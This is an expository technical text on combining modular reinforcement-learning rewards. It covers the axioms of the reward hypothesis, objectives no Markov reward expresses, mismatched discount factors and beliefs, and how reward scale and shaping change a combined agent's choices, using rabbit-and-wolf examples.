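The first four axioms are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the basis of expected utility theory. They already allow a kind of cumulative reward, because they imply that every history has a utility. The designer can reward each step by the increase in utility it brings, and the rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that happened before it, so computing it may require remembering the entire history up to that point.

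The fifth axiom removes this dependence. With it, utility takes the form

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the step $t$ followed by the history $h$. The reward $r(t)$ now depends only on the current step, which makes it a Markov reward. The preferences determine $r$ except for its scale. To state the axiom without using utilities, Bowling and colleagues require indifference between two lotteries:

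$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

If $\gamma(t)=1$, these are fair coin tosses, and the designer doesn't care which of the two histories the extra step delays.

The key and the map can break this axiom. Let $A$ be picking up the map, $B$ waiting, and $t$ picking up the key. On their own, $A$ and $B$ are both worth 0. After $t$, $A$ is worth 1 and $B$ is still worth 0. No discount turns a difference of 0 into a difference of 1. Including what the robot is carrying in its observations fixes the problem, because picking up the key while holding the map is then a different step and can have its own reward. A single reward function on a richer state can therefore express a goal that separate rewards for the key and the map cannot.

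Bowling and colleagues don't claim that every goal satisfies the axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question the completeness axiom in particular. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice have no common measure, but a designer who writes a single reward function has to compare them.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, extend Harsanyi's theorem to parts that can't compare every pair of lotteries. Each part has a set of utility functions and ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if every function in the set does. For example, the designer of a food module might think that a carrot is worth between one and three berries. Kurata and Nakamura require that if no part ranks a lottery at least as high as another, the whole doesn't either. They also assume that there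 are two outcomes, one of which has higher utility than the other under every utility function. Then, whichever function is picked from each part's set, the whole's set contains a weighted sum of the picked functions, up to a constant. The designer thus gets many sums instead of one, and when they rank actions differently, the agent needs some other way to choose.

### Objectives that no single reward expresses

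Designers often want something other than a weighted sum, such as putting safety before everything else or maximising performance within a limit on damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as such an objective. They prove that if any Markov reward can do this, some weighted sum of the component rewards can too.

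This result resembles Harsanyi's theorem but doesn't follow directly from it, because Harsanyi considered all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. An agent may have infinitely many possible histories, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

Skalse and Abate show that four common objectives have no equivalent Markov reward except in degenerate cases:

| Objective | How it ranks policies | When a single reward can still express it |
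|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | By the first component's return, using the next one only to break ties | All components that distinguish between policies rank them in the same or exactly opposite order |
| Worst component | By the lowest of the components' returns | One component always has the lowest return |
| Thresholds | By the number of components that reach their targets | Each target is within reach of every policy or of none |
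| Constraint | By the second component's return, provided that the first reaches a minimum | Both components rank policies identically, or the constraint never makes a difference |

Returns here are expected returns, which cannot represent a strict priority between goals because strict priority violates the continuity axiom. Suppose a designer gives avoiding the wolf absolute priority over food, and consider three outcomes: being safe with a meal, being safe without one, and being caught. Continuity requires some gamble between the first and the last to be exactly as good as being safe without a meal. But any gamble with a chance of being caught is worse, and a gamble with no such chance is the safe meal, which is better.

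A constraint can violate independence. Suppose plan A gives 1 unit of food and a safety score of 0, while plan B gives 3 units and a score of −1. A designer who wants as much food as possible with an average safety score of at least 0 prefers A. Plan C gives no food and a safety score of 1. A coin toss between A and C averages 0.5 food and 0.5 safety, while a coin toss between B and C averages 1.5 food and 0 safety. Both coin tosses meet the constraint, so the designer prefers the one between B and C. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained problems don't always fit the reward hypothesis.

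How much these results matter depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to put every policy in the right order. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The designer can give a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for all others. But the designer must already know the policy to write this reward, which also ranks the other policies by how often they choose the same actions as that policy. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter definition because learning algorithms usually stop at an imperfect policy, so the order of imperfect policies matters.

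A sum can still produce the best policy under strict priority in a world with finitely many states and actions, if the weight on the first component is large enough. Suppose that the safety returns of any two deterministic policies are either equal or at least 0.001 apart, and that their food returns never differ by more than 50. Any weight above 50,000 on safety is then enough. But in a new world with smaller differences in safety or more food, the same weight may let the agent trade safety for food.

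A designer can define a task more loosely by naming a set of acceptable policies, ordering some of the policies, or ordering some of the possible histories. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that each of these kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, and the designer accepts only policies that take different actions in them, either left then right or right then left. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each room. Going left in both rooms is then optimal too, although the designer doesn't accept it. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or establish that none exists.

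Attitudes to risk cause similar trouble even with only one component. A designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to a gamble that returns 11 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, although the gamble averages 5.5. Expected utility theory handles this preference by applying a function that flattens out as returns grow, such as a logarithm, and maximising its average. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce this objective for all possible histories if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If a reward ranks the histories in the same order as the original, its returns must equal the original returns multiplied by a positive factor, plus a constant. A Markov reward fails here because whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already collected, which the reward ignores unless the state records it.

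Skalse and Abate's last class of tasks concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does, as in the instruction "always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, a designer can list the states from which no return is possible and penalise them. But that list changes with the environment, so no ordinary reward function expresses the instruction in every environment. This limit is especially relevant to reusable components, because a designer can't put the instruction into the reward of a component meant for environments they haven't seen.

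### "Reward is enough" and the reply

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Their reward is a scalar (a single number), and they write that it "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" as well as different attitudes to time and risk. They argue that a solution to the general problem also covers special cases, such as learning with several objectives, while a solution to a special case doesn't usually generalise.

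Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, think this gets the relation backwards. A scalar reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for lists also work for single numbers, but not the other way round. They accept that a scalar reward may be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge or learn by imitation. But they argue that agents have to balance conflicting objectives, and that a scalar cannot express some ways of doing so, such as strict priority. They point out that animals have separate drives that work on different time scales, since pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days.

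They also give two practical reasons for keeping the objectives separate. An agent that learns about every component can adapt quickly when the desired trade-off changes, but one that has seen only the total has to learn again. They also think that maximising a scalar reward, even if it could produce general intelligence, would carry an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues ask whether a reward-maximising agent would develop intelligent abilities, and a list of objectives without a scalar form doesn't show that it wouldn't. Their remark about risk is too broad for Markov rewards, though it holds for many attitudes to risk if the reward can depend on the history. A list of rewards doesn't determine an action without a rule for weighing the entries. If the resulting preferences satisfy the first four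 axioms, a history-dependent scalar reward can express them. The argument about changing trade-offs is stronger, because it is a good reason to learn the components separately even when the goal is a weighted sum.

### Compromises that no weights select

Vamplew and colleagues also object, more specifically, that a weighted sum can never select some Pareto-efficient outcomes, whatever the weights. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative improves one component without making another worse, and these outcomes form the Pareto front. A weighted sum misses the outcomes on any part of the front that curves inwards.

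Suppose that a rabbit has three policies, each with a certain result. The fourth row shows a coin toss between the first two:

| Policy | Average food return | Average safety return | Average of the lower return in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forage in the open | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the burrow | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Forage near the burrow | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between open and burrow | 5 | 5 | 0 |

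Without the coin toss, foraging near the burrow is Pareto-efficient, because each of the other two policies is worse in one respect. But if food has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the other two policies are worth $10w$ and $10(1-w)$, while foraging near the burrow is worth 4. One of the other two is always worth at least 5, so foraging near the burrow never maximizes the sum.

This objection no longer holds if the policy may be random and only expected returns matter. Tossing the coin once at the start gives each component an expected return of 5, so the compromise that the sum missed, which gives each 4, is no longer efficient. More generally, if the agent can mix any two policies, the possible pairs of expected returns form a convex region. At every point on the front of a convex region, some straight line touches the region without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives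 weights for which the point has the highest weighted sum.

This means only that no other policy has a higher sum. The agent may still choose a different policy with the same sum. At equal weights, foraging in the open, staying in the burrow and tossing a coin between them are all worth 5, so a learner may settle on any of them. If the designer raises the weight on food from 0.49 to 0.51, the best policy changes from staying in the burrow to foraging in the open. A designer who wants balanced average returns must add a constraint or some other rule. This designer values the coin toss above either of the policies it mixes, which violates independence. That preference can be reasonable when the components stand for two people who share a robot, because tossing a coin gives each of them a chance.

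Randomising doesn't help a designer who needs both components in the same run. In every run, the coin toss gives the rabbit either food or safety, so the lower of the two returns is always 0. If the designer cares about that lower return, foraging near the burrow is best, because its lower return averages 4. This designer can satisfy all four axioms of expected utility, but food and safety are not additively independent, just as the key and the map were not. The designer needs a reward that depends jointly on food and safety, and no weighted sum of separate food and safety rewards can replace it.

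## Components with different horizons or different beliefs

Whoever builds a module chooses its rewards, its discount factor, and the environment it is trained in. They often choose the discount factor just to make learning fast or stable, and the environment determines which effects of each action the module's values reflect. If modules differ in either, adding their values can give the wrong result, even when all the rewards use the same scale and the system's designer wants a weighted sum.

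### Work and play

Pitis illustrates the trouble with discount factors using an agent that either works or plays each day. The world has only one state, so today's choice doesn't affect what the agent can do tomorrow. A day of play gives the play component a reward of 0.5, and this component has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work gives the work component 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. To value a plan, the agent works out each component's return with that component's own discount factor and adds the two:

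| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work every day after that. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Seen from today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and work is also worth more on every later day. So the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But the next day it repeats the calculation, gets the same values and plays again. Because it postpones work every day, its total is 1.00, the lowest of the four plans.

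Q-decomposition doesn't prevent this. Its modules evaluate the policy the agent actually follows, but here future rewards add the same amount to the value of both actions. The summed value of playing is therefore always 0.2 higher than the value of working, so the agent always plays.

No policy that uses the same rule every day can match the best plan. Always working gives 3.00, and playing on some randomly chosen days only lowers this. Feinberg and Shwartz show in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* that, more generally, when the objective is a sum of returns with different discount factors, there may not be any policy that depends only on the current state and comes close to the best value. This holds even with finitely many states and actions, and even if the policy can choose actions randomly. Policies that also depend on the time step can get arbitrarily close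 to the best value.

### Why the discount factors must be equal

Pitis proves that no choice of weights avoids the problem. The theorem concerns preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy for everything that follows. It asks for a combined preference that meets the two premises of Harsanyi's theorem, expected utility and Pareto indifference, as well as the following conditions:

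- Dynamic consistency: the agent's preference today between two ways of continuing after an action is the same as its preference once it has taken that action.
- Two technical conditions: the method of combining works for any set of component preferences, including ones with different discount factors, and it ignores no component.

If there are at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two, no combined preference meets all of these conditions.

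The proof values the same choice in two ways. Suppose the agent has just taken an action and could continue in either of two ways. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the differences between these continuations for the two components, measured from tomorrow. By Harsanyi's theorem, today's combined value is a weighted sum of the components' values. Each component discounts tomorrow by its own factor, so today's difference is

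$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2$$

Dynamic consistency gives the combined agent a discount factor of its own, $\gamma_\Sigma$. One can therefore also add up the components tomorrow and then discount the result:

$$\gamma_\Sigma\,(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2)$$

The two expressions must be equal for every pair of continuations. If two continuations are equally good for the first component but not for the second, then $\Delta_1 = 0$, so $\gamma_2 = \gamma_\Sigma$. Similarly, a pair that is equally good for only the second component gives $\gamma_1 = \gamma_\Sigma$. The three policies supply such pairs, because a suitable mixture of two of them can be exactly as good for one component as the third.

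In the work-and-play example, suppose the agent will work from the day after tomorrow onward, so that only tomorrow's reward depends on its choice. Today, it values playing tomorrow at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it prefers to work tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, those rewards are no longer discounted. Playing is then worth 0.5 and working 0.3, so the agent prefers to play.

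If all the discount factors are equal, the conflict disappears and an ordinary weighted sum meets the conditions. Pitis remarks that earlier research on combining tasks assumed equal discount factors without justification, and gives the averaging of soft values by Haarnoja and colleagues as one example.

Economists had found a similar conflict among people who share one stream of consumption. Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if the people discount the future differently at all, every Pareto-efficient way of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent unless one person decides everything. Adding up the utilities also produces a present bias, meaning extra impatience about the immediate future. Suppose a planner gives equal weight to two people with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. The planner values a unit of utility for both at 1 today, 0.7 tomorrow, 0.53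 in two days and 0.427 in three days. That value falls by 30% over the first day, 24% over the second and 19% over the third. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, three quarters of the subjects who acted as social planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2015) distinguish time consistency from time invariance. Preferences are time-consistent if a plan that is best at one date is still best at all later dates, and time-invariant if they don't change when all dates shift by the same amount. A single person with a constant discount factor has both properties, but a group can be time-consistent without being time-invariant. The procrastinating agent never gets round to working because it is time-invariant, valuing plans on its hundredth day exactly as it did on its first.

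### Weights that depend on history

Pitis's way out is to give up time invariance. The combined agent remains consistent if the weight of each component changes after every step in proportion to that component's discount factor:

$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}$$

With $\gamma_\Sigma = 0.9$ and initial weights of 1, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play shrinks:

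| Day | Weight on play | Weighted reward for playing | Weighted reward for working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The agent now plays on the first day and works on every later day, as it had planned.

The reward for playing depends on how much time has passed, so it is no longer Markov in the original state. Adding one number per component to the state, the product of the ratios $\gamma_i/\gamma_\Sigma$ so far, makes the reward Markov again, so standard learning algorithms apply. This also works when a component's discount factor depends on the state and action. Adding whole histories to the state would be impractical, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

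The theorem doesn't determine $\gamma_\Sigma$. Pitis suggests that it could be the largest of the components' discount factors, or could be chosen so that the weights always add up to 1. He leaves the choice open because he regards it as a normative question, and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work. With constant discount factors, the choice doesn't affect the plan above, since a larger $\gamma_\Sigma$ lowers the later weights by just enough to compensate.

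A more serious drawback is that the component with the highest discount factor eventually outweighs the others. Suppose FindFood has a discount factor of 0.9 and AvoidWolf one of 0.99. After 50 steps, FindFood's weight relative to AvoidWolf's has fallen to less than a hundredth of its initial value. The rabbit's tasks never end, so a rabbit that kept following its first plan would soon have almost no reason to eat. If FindFood's designer chose 0.9 only to speed up learning, this effect is unintended.

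### Giving up consistency instead

The first plan has so much power because dynamic consistency requires all later choices to follow the preferences held at the start. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and considers it a strong reason not to rely on dynamic consistency over long periods. People's preferences change, and a system that serves several generations shouldn't have to carry out the wishes of the first.

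Dropping the condition entirely brings back the procrastinator, which plans for 3.20 and gets 1.00. The agent can no longer commit itself, so it can't count on its own later behaviour when it accepts a loss now or puts one off. Another option is to choose the single fixed policy that is best on average over all days, which in the example is always working, for 3.00. But this policy misses an improvement, because the agent could have played on the first day without making any later day worse. Economists have shown that, with infinitely many generations, no rule can both take every such improvement and treat all generations equally.

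Pitis proposes two compromises. In the first, the agent commits to its current plan for a fixed number of steps, after which the weights return to their initial values. The first day's planner loses little because later rewards are discounted. Playing once and then working for 30 days is already worth about 3.09, more than always working, whatever happens afterwards. The agent plays again each time the weights reset.

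The second compromise, historical discounting, replaces the reset with a moving average. At each step the new weight is $\eta$ times the weight that consistency would require plus $1-\eta$ times the component's current initial weight, where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. The agent keeps to its first plan forever if $\eta = 1$ and plans afresh at each step if $\eta = 0$.

Pitis tests this on an agent whose preferences shift over the first ten days from ordinary play to occasional play, which gives a reward only after a long enough break. With $\eta = 1$, the agent plays once and then works forever, for a value of 3.200 to the first day's planner. With $\eta = 0.9$, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, for a value of 3.105. With $\eta = 0$, it plays for five days before settling into the same ten-day cycle, and the value falls to 2.635. In this example, a small departure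 from consistency lowers the first planner's value by about 3% and lets the later preferences take effect. The size of this loss in larger problems is unknown, and someone still has to choose $\eta$.

### Parties that expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to a plan's outcomes. If two parties disagree about these probabilities, the plan is a different lottery for each of them. Averaging a weighted sum of their utilities over the outcomes then requires a single set of probabilities, which the theorem doesn't provide.

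Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives an example in which no fixed weights lead to an efficient compromise. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The cake will look either red or green to the robot. Alice is 90% sure that it will look red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour as such. The robot could follow either of these plans:

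| Plan | Value expected by Alice | Value expected by Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Red: all to Alice. Green: all to Bob | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

Both prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour. But a robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry it out. Let Alice's weight be $r$ and Bob's $1-r$. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice is worth $30r$, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth $30(1-r)$. So whatever the colour, the robot gives Alice the whole cake if $r$ is above 2/3, gives it all to Bob if $r$ is below 1/3, and splits it in between. At exactly 2/3 the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving Alice all of it, so it could let the colour decide. But Bob would never get more than half, so he would expect at most 20.

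Critch derives the rule that every efficient policy must follow instead. Let $o$ be everything the robot has observed so far, and $P_i(o)$ the probability that party $i$'s initial beliefs give to these observations, given the robot's actions. For some initial weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the robot always chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$w_1\,P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1 \mid o,a] \;+\; w_2\,P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2 \mid o,a]$$

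The robot evaluates each party's utility $U_i$ with that party's own beliefs. It also multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what happened, so the party that predicts better gains influence. With equal initial weights and a red cake, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Alice's share of the total weight is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake.

The proof turns the two parties into a single imaginary decision problem. At the start, a hidden coin picks the first party with probability $w_1$ or the second with probability $w_2$. The chosen party is right about the world, and only its utility counts. A policy is efficient exactly when it is optimal for this problem for some pair of weights. An optimal agent would update its estimate of how the coin fell after every observation, and the updated probabilities are the shifting weights. *Servant of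 Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) points out that if both parties have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number. Their ratio then stays fixed, which gives Harsanyi's weighted sum as a special case.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tests the rule on a grid with two goals. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that a move fails with probability 0.2. In a world where moves never failed, the agent first headed for goal 2 and turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplies the second party's relative weight by 0.8, so eight of them reduce it to about 17% of its initial value. In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move happened to fail. The first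 party had considered this impossible, so its weight immediately dropped to zero.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing party would expect at each step. In the world without failures, the second party's expectation stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. A party in this position may want to withdraw from an agreement it was happy to sign.

Critch lists other limits of the rule. It doesn't determine the initial weights, and a robot that serves only Alice is also efficient. It assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still doesn't want to change its own. If Alice suspects that Bob has already seen the cake, she should try to learn from him rather than bet against him. The parties may also gain by misreporting their beliefs.

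### When the agent knows better

Pitis objects that this kind of bargain is wasteful when the agent has better information than the parties. Suppose the robot knows that the two colours are equally likely. By its estimate, the bet gives Alice and Bob 15 each, while splitting the cake would give them 20 each, so the robot would be carrying out a plan it expects to be worse for both. Pitis concludes that one should try to unify the probabilities, for example by evaluating every party's utility with the agent's beliefs. Harsanyi's theorem then applies again.

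*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) describes a related worry, that two people may prefer the same option for incompatible reasons, as Alice and Bob do when each expects to win. Mongin called such cases spurious unanimity. He had proved that if a group has a single set of probabilities and a single utility function, and respects every unanimous preference, its preferences must be those of one member, unless all members have the same beliefs or the same utilities. This result does not apply to Critch's robot, which keeps a separate set of probabilities for each party. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler instead require the group to respect unanimity only when all members agree on the probabilities of the outcomes. The group's utility is then a weighted combination of the members' utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted combination of their beliefs. With equal weights,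 Alice and Bob's robot would assign both colours equal probability and split the cake.

The right answer depends on whether the parties have to consent. Two companies or two countries will judge a shared system by their own beliefs before they agree to build it, and they will more readily accept a plan from which each expects 27 than one from which each expects 20. They have no reason to defer to the system's probabilities unless they trust it, and if they did trust it, they would revise their own beliefs and stop wanting the bet.

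Modules in a program don't have to consent to anything, so Pitis's answer suits them better. A FindFood module trained on a grid without a wolf learned its values as if being caught were impossible. If the agent treated the module as a party under Critch's rule, FindFood's weight would drop to zero permanently the first time the wolf caught the rabbit, and the rabbit would stop looking for food because of a gap in the module's training. The designer would do better to keep FindFood's reward function and relearn its values from the combined agent's experience in the new world. This means the designer can safely reuse only the reward function from the downloaded module.

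## Why separately written rewards have no common scale

A designer can reuse only the modules' reward functions and relearn the values with one discount factor. The agent still has to add the rewards, though, and whoever wrote each reward function was free to choose its unit. Watching a module doesn't reveal the unit of its reward, because very different reward functions can produce identical behaviour.

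### Two actions and one factor

Suppose that the rabbit sees food with a wolf not far behind it, and can either approach or retreat. The modules give the following values (invented for illustration):

| Action | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Sum | Sum with AvoidWolf × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Retreat | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

With the original values, the rabbit approaches because FindFood's value for approaching is 0.6 higher than its value for retreating, while AvoidWolf's is only 0.3 lower. If AvoidWolf's author had written every reward $k$ times as large, its difference would be $0.3k$, and the rabbit would retreat for any $k$ above 2. A rabbit controlled by AvoidWolf alone retreats for every positive $k$, so testing the module by itself can't show which $k$ is right.

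Multiplying both modules' rewards by the same positive factor does not change which policy is best. But separately written rewards do not specify the ratio between their units, which is the exchange rate between food and safety. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine this ratio either, and an instruction to weight food and safety equally has no definite meaning until someone fixes both units.

The critical factor also differs between states. When the wolf is far away, AvoidWolf's values might differ by only 0.01, and $k$ would have to exceed 60 to outweigh the same preference for food. An agent with a badly scaled module can therefore act well in most states and choose badly only where the goals conflict.

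### Adding a constant

Authors also choose a zero point for each reward function. If a task never ends, adding a constant to all of one module's rewards changes the value of every action equally, so the ranking of actions stays the same, both in that module and in the sum.

This is no longer true if an episode can end early. Suppose that a meal gives 1 and ends the episode, all other steps give 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The module eats as soon as it can. If its author adds 0.2 to every reward, eating now is worth 1.2, but never eating is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the module stops eating. Subtracting a constant can make a module end an episode it would otherwise prolong. A module that gets −1 when the wolf catches the rabbit, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise avoids the wolf. If 0.2 is subtracted from every reward, meeting the wolf at once is worth −1.2 and surviving forever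 is worth −2, so the module heads for the wolf.

Someone who writes a reward module for a task that never ends has no reason to notice such a constant, because it creates an incentive only when somebody else reuses the module in a task where episodes end.

### Rewards that guide learning

Programmers often add small rewards to speed up learning, for example for each step towards the food. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that never changes the best policy. The programmer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which gives each state a number, and adds

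$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every step from $s$ to $s'$. In the discounted total, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the first state. This remainder is the same whatever the agent does. Apart from this potential-based shaping and multiplying or shifting the rewards, any change can lead to a worse policy in some world.

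The cancellation requires the potential to be zero in every final state, a condition specified in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). Adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to shaping with the same potential in every state, so it is harmless only in endless tasks, which have no final states. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial action values include the potential, so shaping gives a learner a head start without changing its goal.

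Shaping is also harmless in a sum if all the modules use the same discount factor, because their extra rewards then add up to shaping with the weighted sum of their potentials. The condition matters because the extra reward contains $\gamma$, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly defines shaping relative to a given discount factor.

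Suppose FindFood's author chose a discount factor of 0.9 and set the potential to minus the number of cells between the rabbit and the food. Eating gives 1 and ends the episode. A rabbit four cells away then has these options:

| Discount factor of the agent | Walk to the food | Stand still forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, as in the shaping reward | 4.73 | 4.00 |
| 0.99, with the shaping reward unchanged | 5.51 | 40.00 |

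With the author's discount factor, the rabbit walks to the food. If a designer raises the discount factor to 0.99 so the agent can plan further ahead for the wolf, the shaping reward instead rewards the rabbit for staying hungry. Adding a new way for episodes to end can cause a similar failure. An author writing for a world without a wolf has no reason to set the potential to zero where a wolf might catch the rabbit.

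Another change, replacing the penalty for an outcome with its average, is harmless only while the world's transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose a path leads to a wolf encounter one time in ten. A penalty of 10 for each encounter and a penalty of 1 for each use of the path have the same average, so they produce the same action values. If the wolf is there half the time in a new world, the first penalty averages 5 per use of the path, while the second is still 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred only from action values in one world can be wrong by any amount wherever the new world's transitions differ.

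### How much a module's choices reveal

Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data of various kinds. Four of their results bear directly on adding rewards:

| What one knows about the module | What remains undetermined | What this means for a sum |
|---|---|---|
| All its best actions in every state | The size of its preference for a best action over any other, which can vary by state | The trade-off is open in every state where the modules disagree |
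| Its preferences between all gambles on whole sequences of steps | One positive factor, and some shaping | One exchange rate is missing |
| How often it prefers one sequence to another, with errors of a known kind and size | Some shaping | The scale is known |
| The exact return of every sequence | Some shaping | The scale is known |

None of these kinds of data determines the reward for steps that the agent can never reach.

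The second row shows the most that error-free choices can reveal. Even observing a module's choices among all possible gambles would not reveal the scale of its reward. Skalse and colleagues note that, in a fixed world, the ambiguity most kinds of data leave about a reward does no harm if the goal is to compute the best policy for that reward. Adding rewards requires more information, because the scale of a module's reward affects the sum but not the module's own best policy.

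The random errors in the third row could help put rewards on a common scale, because they reveal how strong a preference is. A module that picks the worse of two options 45% of the time presumably has a weaker preference than one that does so 1% of the time. But converting these percentages into rewards requires knowing how the errors arise. The same is true when rewards are learned from human judgements.

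### Multiplying the wolf's reward by ten

Simpkins and Isbell tested the effect of scale in their rabbit world. They measured performance with a score that was separate from the modules' rewards. The third and fifth columns below add up the rewards they chose:

| Event in one step | FindFood + AvoidWolf | Sum | Score | Sum with AvoidWolf × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rabbit eats | 1.0 + 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 2.0 |
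| The rabbit meets the wolf | −0.1 − 1.0 | −1.1 | 0 | −10.1 |
| Neither | −0.1 + 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

They trained GM-Sarsa, the additive agent, once with the original rewards and once with AvoidWolf's rewards multiplied by 10, as if another author had written that module. The discount factor was 0.9. At a hundred points during training, they paused learning and measured the average score per step while the agent always took its highest-valued action.

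The agent with the rescaled module levelled off at a lower score. Simpkins and Isbell present the results as learning curves and call the drop significant, but don't state the final scores. An agent with a learned arbitrator showed no such drop.

The table shows why the score fell. With the original rewards, the sum is exactly 2.2 × (score − 0.5), so it ranks policies in the same order as the score. Compared with an uneventful step, a meal adds 1.1 to the sum and a wolf encounter subtracts 1.1. After the rescaling, a meal still adds 1.1 but an encounter subtracts 11, so the agent should give up almost ten meals to avoid one encounter. The agent pursued a different goal from the one the researchers measured, so its lower score doesn't mean it learned badly. If the researchers had counted a death as ten times as bad as a meal is good, the rescaled rewards would have matched the score and the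 original ones would not.

The test shows that rescaling one module can change what the combined agent does, as the mathematics predicts, and that the effect is large enough to see in practice. It used one small grid and two modules, and rescaled only one of them, by a single factor.

In his dissertation, Simpkins works through a case in which FindFood's rewards are the ones that become ten times as large. The wolf stands to the right of the rabbit, with the food just beyond it. His simplified calculation looks only a couple of steps ahead and gives AvoidWolf 0.5 for a safe step, rather than 0.1:

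| Move | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Sum | Sum with FindFood × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, into the wolf | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 7.60 |
| Left, away from both | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.57 | 7.15 |

The dissertation gives 0.72 for FindFood's value of moving left, but its formula yields 0.62, which matches the 6.2 it uses in the calculation with larger rewards. The error doesn't affect either decision: the rabbit still moves away from the wolf with the original rewards and walks into it with the larger food rewards. The decision changes when the food rewards are multiplied by more than 7.5. Rescaling can make an agent reckless as well as too cautious.

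### More scales and larger games

Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a broader test with neural networks. They used a rabbit world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert, and trained each agent from five random starting points. When they tried five sets of reward scales in the rabbit world, the additive agent was unstable and ended with a lower score on many of them. For their main comparison, they chose a setting where food rewards were much larger than rewards for avoiding the predator. The additive agent largely ignored the predator and died quickly.

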